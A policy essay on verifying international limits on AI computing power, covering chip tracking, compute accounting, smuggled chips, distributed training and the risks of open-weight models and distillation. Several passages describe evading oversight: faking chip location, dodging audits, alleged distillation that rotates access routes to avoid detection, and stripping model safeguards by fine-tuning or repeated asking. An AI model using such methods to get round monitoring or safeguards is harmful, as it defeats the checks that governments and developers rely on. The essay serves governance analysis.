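An owner can move chips after the inspectors have left. Location checks are meant to reveal this without another visit. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key. Data travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending its message, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. It cannot be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

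The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require some way to tell whether exported AI chips have reached a prohibited country. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that chipmakers would also have to share credible information about diversion with the government.

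The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a requirement, and the department could choose site audits instead of location signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill refers to "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the worry is reasonable. A company that knew when auditors were coming might set up dummy servers, as in the alleged Super Micro scheme.

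The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that a Georgetown University research centre had concluded in September that signals were also the cheapest tracking method.

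Nvidia's products are better evidence than Foster's account. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers use to monitor their chips and that can identify which country the chips are in. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use the software. This suggests that tracking works when the customer cooperates, but it is still unclear whether it works when the customer tampers with the software.

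Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by early December, congressional leaders had agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* says the act could create new compliance costs for Nvidia.

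The act could help enforce export controls but would do less for an agreed limit. It covers only chips abroad, while a large part of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. China would also have little reason to accept an American company's software as proof of where American chips were. The signals would locate a chip but could not switch it off. Foster plans a stricter bill that would require every advanced chip to verify a licence before it could run. Whoever issued the licences could then shut down data centres in other countries, which foreign governments would probably find much harder to accept than tracking.

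### What the chips were doing

Registered chips in the right building can still be used for a banned training run. Inspectors could check for this by comparing the total time the chips were available with the time their owner can explain, a method researchers call compute accounting.

For example, 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the owner can prove what the chips did for 95 percent of that time, the remaining 360,000 chip-hours are still enough for about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP at the speed MIRI assumes, which is above its limit. Inspectors would therefore have to account for more than 96 percent of the chip-hours at this one data centre, and also watch for runs spread over several months or sites.

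Owners could prove what a chip did in several ways, but each requires a different kind of cooperation:

- An AI developer hands over its code and data, and inspectors repeat part of the job to see whether they get the same result. They need a computer that both governments trust and that cannot leak the developer's secrets.
- A data-centre operator lets inspectors attach devices that record the traffic between chips or measure their power use. The inspectors then check whether these measurements fit the job that the operator declared.
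- A chip designer builds in features that record what the chip has done. Other governments have to be sure that the designer has not added a secret way round them.

Baker and colleagues think that each of these approaches could eventually provide strong evidence, but that owners could probably evade the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. Their RAND working paper, which had not yet been formally peer reviewed, lists unsolved problems such as detecting code disguised as a harmless job. Scher and Thiergart were more optimistic about adding secure processors to existing chips. In 2024 they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

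A simpler option is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Training depends on fast links, whereas running a finished model mostly involves taking in and sending out text. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but allow only a slow connection to the rest of the data centre. The chips could then run a model for customers but would be inefficient for a large training run. This limit needs only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see the owner's code, though they would have to keep monitoring the cables.

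If no method gives enough assurance, the MIRI draft would make owners switch off their chips until one does. Inspectors can verify a shutdown fairly easily, but the owners would lose their business, and cloud companies would have a strong reason to oppose the treaty. The draft could therefore start with inspectors on site all the time, which is much more intrusive than the occasional visits chemical plants receive.

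### Chips sold before the register

The MIRI draft gives governments 120 days to find and register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, but its own timetable for finding them runs to two years. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to find clusters above 10,000 on the first day, above 1,000 by the tenth day and above 100 by the hundredth. They allow the full two years for clusters between 16 and 100, and do not expect authorities ever to find every chip. Many owners could therefore break the treaty undetected for more than a year, and some would do so by mistake.

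Missing some chips outside large clusters would have a limited effect on the total, because most chips are in large clusters. But a government that planned to cheat could hide chips before the register opened, and smugglers have probably brought hundreds of thousands into China. Sales records would be little help in finding the smuggled chips, because they list false buyers.

Hidden chips eventually fail. If a government hid 200,000 H100s, could not get any more and lost 10 percent of the remaining chips each year, it would have about 118,000 after five years. Tracking new chips would therefore gradually reduce the problem of hidden stocks, if nothing else changed.

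### When training needs fewer chips

MIRI's draft cites a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. If this continued, 5 chips could do the work of 16 after one year, and a single chip could do it within three years. After five years, better training methods would have more than made up for chips wearing out, since the 118,000 surviving chips could train a model that would have needed about 29 million at the start.

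Any fixed limit on computation depends on this trend, which may slow down or speed up. The draft therefore also bans research that would make AI training or AI chips much more efficient. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but consider it necessary. They think at most tens of thousands of people have the skills to make such advances, so governments could monitor them through interviews and informants. This might be harder than monitoring data centres, because a researcher can have an idea without leaving a trace in electricity bills or sales records. It would also move supervision from what companies own to what their employees may study and publish, which many people would reject even if they accept supervision of company property.

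Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, has about a third of an H100's total processing performance. A room with 49 of them would exceed MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, so the treaty would cover it. Owners of individual cards would not have to register, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer cards out of their analysis. Gaming cards have less memory and slower connections than AI chips, so they are poorly suited to training large models today. But if training needed only a few chips, consumer hardware would become important too, and inspectors would have to watch ordinary homes. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be possible and think it would be wrong in any case.

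### Training at many small sites

A developer can also spread one training run over several places. In November 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-1, a model it had trained on up to 14 servers across three continents. Each server had eight H100s, which is below MIRI's limit. The training used roughly 6 × 10^22 FLOP, six times the amount that would require approval under the draft and about a seventeenth of the amount it would ban.

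INTELLECT-1 was a small model by the standards of 2024, and it is uncertain how well such methods work for the largest runs. But even inefficient methods can be a problem. If 100 sites each had 16 H100s and lost four fifths of their speed to slow connections, they would still reach 10^24 FLOP in about 36 days.

The draft closes the legal gap by counting chips as one cluster if they work together, wherever they are. It also bans research on distributed training that would help people avoid monitoring. These rules would be hard to enforce because no satellite could find a site with 16 chips, and the traffic between sites could look like ordinary internet use. Scher and Thiergart gave this as one of their reasons for tracking chips instead of data centres. A custody record would show that one buyer had acquired 1,600 H100s, wherever it put them, but would be much less useful if the chips belonged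 to a hundred companies that appeared unrelated.

### What a few suppliers can do

Chip production would be the hardest part of the system to evade. ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and three companies supply nearly all high-bandwidth memory. Koopmanschap and Barten think building a secret factory for leading AI chips is infeasible for now. A government that refused inspections would soon have trouble getting new chips.

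Under the MIRI draft, members could buy chips from each other fairly freely, while exports to outsiders would normally be refused. This would give governments and their companies a commercial reason to join, as the chemical treaty did. The rules for chipmaking machines are stricter, and even a sale between members would need the agreement of both the United States and China, because a country that left the treaty could keep making chips with them for many years.

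This leverage applies only to new chips, not to those already in private data centres. It may also decline, because China is building its own chip industry. The United States and its allies currently control most of the important suppliers, and China might see a treaty that restricted new factories as a way to keep it dependent. The draft gives China a veto as compensation, which protects it from new rules it dislikes but would not help it buy machines that the United States refused to approve.

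Taiwan, where TSMC has most of its factories, is a further complication because China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the IAEA inspects its nuclear sites under an agreement that also involves the United States.

### If a government expels the inspectors

The MIRI draft leaves working chips in place, so a government that openly broke the agreement could take over private data centres at once. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about three hours, long before other governments could respond. They would have more time if a dangerous model needed a far longer run, such as one of 10^27 FLOP, which would take the same cluster almost four months.

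Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and closing the factories instead, after which they think a government might need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected this because people would lose the benefits of existing AI, and because they expected strong monitoring and a willingness to enforce the rules to be enough. The draft also puts chips in fewer places, partly so that other countries could disable them if necessary. This would allow a faster response, but a private data centre could become a military target because of what its government decided to do with it.

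## Open-weight models and limits on computing power

If a developer publishes a model's weights, a government can use the model without buying, renting or seizing the chips that trained it. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the training took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly six times the limit proposed in the MIRI draft treaty. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the trained model without repeating that computation.

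Publishing a model's weights permanently removes the developer's power to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute. The other channels usually leave somebody with a way to intervene later. A cloud company can end a rental, and a smuggled chip has one owner at a time and eventually wears out.

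After a model's weights are released publicly, a limit on computing power can no longer keep a government from having that model. The limit can still stop the government from training a stronger one, and it restricts how many copies the government can run at once.

### Training, fine-tuning and running a model

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes about six operations per token for each weight in use, while running the finished model takes about two. Kimi K2.5 has roughly a trillion weights but uses 32 billion for any one token, so it needs about 192 billion operations per token in training and about 64 billion when running.

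Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, which changes how it behaves or improves it at a particular job. The table compares the three tasks on 16 H100s, the largest cluster the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored.

| Task | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s at 40% of peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Train Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | About 29 years |
| Fine-tune it on a billion tokens | 1.9 × 10^20 | About 8 hours |
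| Process 100 million tokens | 6.4 × 10^18 | About 17 minutes |

The last two figures are optimistic. Sixteen H100s have enough memory to hold a compressed copy of the model but not to retrain all of it, so the owner would have to train a small set of added weights. Chips also generate text far below their peak speed because they spend much of the time fetching weights from memory, so generating 100 million tokens might take several hours. Even so, fine-tuning takes about 30,000 times less computation than the original training.

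Running a model for many users takes more chips. Suppose a government wants 100,000 officials to use Kimi K2.5 for a million tokens a day each. If its chips run at 10 percent of their peak speed, it needs about 740 H100s. For ten million automated agents that each process ten million tokens a day, it needs about 740,000. The government in the earlier hypothetical country could easily serve its officials within its cap of 100,000 chips. It could not run all the agents, even with the private and rented chips that brought its total to 330,000.

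In 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them at an academy of the People's Liberation Army, described a military chatbot they had built from a model in Meta's Llama series. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical means of stopping them. The case is evidence that a licence cannot keep an army from using a model. It is weaker evidence that the army gained much, because the researchers used a small, outdated model and little training data.

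A cap on governments alone would leave companies free to keep training and releasing stronger models. A ban like MIRI's, which also covers companies, would cut off the supply of stronger models. Governments would still have the models released before the ban and could fine-tune them.

### How far open models trail closed ones

How much a government gains by downloading open-weight models depends on how far they trail the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Epoch AI measured this gap with an index that combines scores from many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the latest date on which no available model was significantly better than that day's best open model. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was about three months.

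The measured gap between open and closed models depends on what counts as catching up. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, above the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 but below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025. Epoch AI's method can treat such a small shortfall as a tie. When Epoch AI required the open model to score strictly higher, the average gap rose to six months.

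Epoch AI gives two reasons why even this estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers work harder to improve their scores on public ones. Closed developers also hold back some of their strongest models. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. If that applies here, the gap is nearly eight months rather than four.

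AISI measured only skill at computer attacks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, it matched a closed model from almost seven months earlier. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed closed models by six to ten months.

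AISI used only a few simulated networks, none with active defenders. It also did little to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The results cannot be extended to other skills, such as biology.

Measuring the gap in months can also understate the difference in ability when the best models improve suddenly. In April 2026, two closed models made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded, and neither GLM-5.2 nor Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, matched them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, found that K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In 41 tests on known flaws in the software behind the Chrome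 browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so in an average of 20.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding that open-weight models trail the leading models by six to seven months on computer attacks. Together, the measurements suggest that a government that can only download models is roughly four to eight months behind. That is a short delay for a state under an arms limit, given that German firms worked for more than a decade after the Treaty of Versailles to keep their submarine designs up to date.

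### Training on another model's answers

A developer can also copy some of a closed model's ability through distillation, by sending it a large number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model when the competitor forbids it.

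In that post, from February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese AI labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. None of the three had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers, according to Just Security.

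In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a more specific accusation. He said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's model Fable to develop Kimi K3. To avoid detection, he said, it used an internal system that switched between several ways of reaching American models. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, a Russian-language report, also describes his claim that Moonshot had bought restricted Nvidia servers and used others in Thailand. Chinese officials had earlier called such accusations groundless.

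The public evidence was that K3 sometimes identified itself as Claude. Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research found this in a significant share of its answers. But text from the internet in a model's training data can also cause this, so it is not proof. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of evidence, and some praised K3's technical innovations. OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot in September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

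Some distillation probably happened, but it is unclear how much of K3's ability came from it. Three American sources have made similar claims, and the accused companies had an obvious motive. However, the accusers compete with those companies, and outsiders cannot inspect the account records.

Distillation still depends on computing power, because the developer needs a capable model to start with and a cap can stop it from training one. But if someone has released such a model, the developer can download it and distil a stronger one into it. Anthropic attributed about 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot. If each contained 2,000 tokens, training a model like Kimi K2.5 on all of them would take about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 1/4,000 of the computing power used in its original training. On 16 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed, this would take about two and a half days.

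Closed developers can defend against distillation because they control access. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by October, Anthropic had stopped users from altering the record of a conversation, a change meant to make Claude's reasoning harder to extract. The US government had threatened sanctions but had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List for distillation.

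### Rules before a release

The developer is the only party that can prevent a release, so it is the natural one to supervise. The United States considered such supervision in 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, studied open models for President Biden. The NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting them. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence on their risks and prepare to act if the evidence changed.

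The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. BIS exempted published weights, as well as closed models weaker than the strongest open one, because a foreign buyer could already download something better. A related provision covered some weights that companies produced abroad with American chips. Holland & Knight reports that BIS never enforced either measure and removed both in November 2026.

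President Trump's administration chose to promote American open models. In June 2026 he signed an order that let the government examine some AI models during the 30 days before release. But *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the testing plan the White House showed companies in August left out American open models. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), by China's state news agency Xinhua, says that only closed models with the most advanced cyberattack abilities would need testing at first, and that their developers would submit them voluntarily. Open models could come under review later if their abilities improved sharply.

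Exempting open models from testing is strange if the aim is to catch dangerous models before they spread. A developer can add safeguards to a closed model after release, but testing an open model is useful only before release. The exemption makes more sense as industrial policy, or as a judgement that American open models are too weak to matter. A bill with a similar purpose advanced in Congress in September. It would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

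Under the European Union's binding AI Act, authorities presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, even if it publishes the weights. Below that level, developers of free open models do not have to supply most of the technical documentation, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

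The threshold misses several strong models. Epoch AI estimates that GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 each took between 4.2 and 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. All four score far above GPT-4, whose training exceeded the threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but it has to identify the model first. The same difficulty affects any treaty that uses training computation to decide which models are dangerous.

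China has so far allowed its companies to release their models. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government wants both and has not yet decided how to balance them.

Earlier that month, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to advanced models. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* says the talks also covered open models, though any limits might apply only to future ones. The Chinese government already has the legal power to block releases, but by October Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, a stronger open model. Because Chinese companies make nearly all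 of the leading open models, a Chinese restriction would slow their spread more than any American rule on exporting weights.

### Hosts, fine-tuners and cloud companies

Once a developer has published the weights, supervisors can turn to the websites that host them. A host can delete a dangerous file or require users to identify themselves, but it cannot recall copies already downloaded. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and somebody posted them publicly about a week later. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing the file directly with each other. The EU AI Act puts its main duties on the model's developer rather than the site that hosts the model.

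Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that fine-tunes a model normally becomes responsible for the new version if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For Kimi K2.5, a third is about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the computation needed to fine-tune it on a billion tokens. Almost nobody who fine-tunes a large model, even to remove its safeguards, would use that much.

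Some fine-tuners sell products, so supervisors can find them. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren 2026) reports that Anysphere, the American company behind the programming tool Cursor, built its own model from Kimi K2.5. But a military laboratory that fine-tunes a model has no reason to tell anyone.

Cloud companies that run open models for customers are easier to supervise because they can check who their customers are, keep records and refuse service, much like the developer of a closed model. Uren reports that in August 2026, 60 percent of the American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open models, most of them Chinese. But users who run models on their own computers do not appear in such figures, and would not appear in the records of a supervised cloud company.

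American officials have focused on who uses Chinese models. In November two House committee chairmen called for banning these models from federal systems and the most sensitive infrastructure, as Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports. The administration also considered making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. These measures might reduce American dependence on China, but would not stop another government from using the same weights.

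### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

Developers can try to build safeguards into the weights, usually by training the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can often reverse this training with a little fine-tuning. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused an attack task, AISI got it to comply without fine-tuning by asking again a few times. K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting attacks.

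*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a 2024 paper by Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues, describes a training method meant to make safeguards more durable. The method simulates attempts to remove the safeguards and adjusts the model to resist them. In the paper's tests, the safeguards withstood thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Later that year, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that small changes to the attack could defeat this method and others.

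A more promising approach is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text, far more than earlier defences had withstood, and the filtering did not lower their performance on unrelated tests. But they could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it with the question, for example from a search engine.

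These were small models, and fine-tuning one on 300 million tokens takes only about half an hour on 16 H100s at 40 percent of peak speed. Having to do this might deter an amateur, but a government can use much more computing power and has its own experts and documents. Filtering is also harder to apply to cyberattacks, because the knowledge needed to attack software overlaps with the knowledge needed to write and repair it.

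### What one more release adds

People who disagree about open models often compare them with different alternatives. Marginal risk is the harm that a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with other open models, closed models and ordinary tools such as search engines, so a dangerous ability matters less if the same people already had it.

In 2025 OpenAI applied this test to its own gpt-oss models before releasing them. It fine-tuned them to be as capable as possible in biology and found that another open model already performed at about the same level. It concluded that the release might add a little risk. OpenAI was judging its own product, but competitors' models were public, so others could repeat the comparison.

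The test can miss risk that builds up over many releases. If ten releases each raise a risk by 7 percent, each looks minor, but together they nearly double it. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next. BIS's 2025 exemption for closed models weaker than the best open one would have worked the same way, since each stronger open release would have exempted more closed models.

The case for restriction is strongest for computer attacks. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the repaired version. Closed models are better at such work, but their developers can monitor customers and block suspicious requests. AISI and CAISI switched off those safeguards when they compared K3 with American models, so they measured a larger gap than an attacker using the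 public versions would face. Open models can also be much cheaper. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Defenders gain from open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model-hosting company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself. Outside researchers also need access to weights for some safety research. But they can do much of this on models that are already public, so another release mainly helps those who want to study that particular model.

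Competition is a better argument for continuing to release new open models. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, according to the congressional investigation that Uren describes. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues that prices fall towards the cost of computing because any company with servers can offer an open model. An old open model cannot hold prices down for long, because customers will pay more for a much better closed one.

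Open weights also make users less dependent on a few companies or states. Microsoft was able to cut off services to an Israeli intelligence unit in 2025 because the unit was using Microsoft's computers. Nobody can cut off a government that runs an open model on its own chips. This independence is a large benefit to a small country that worries about American or Chinese pressure, and a new release adds to it if the model is much better than the last. The same independence is the main problem with open weights for the other parties to a compute limit.

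The Manhattan Institute proposes a compromise in which American developers would release capable models on a regular schedule, after independent tests, in return for legal permission to cooperate on security. A developer could also wait until its model was well behind the best closed ones. If open models are now about six months behind, waiting another six months would give defenders roughly a year to prepare. But all the leading developers, including those in China, would have to wait, because if one released its model early, everyone would have access to it.
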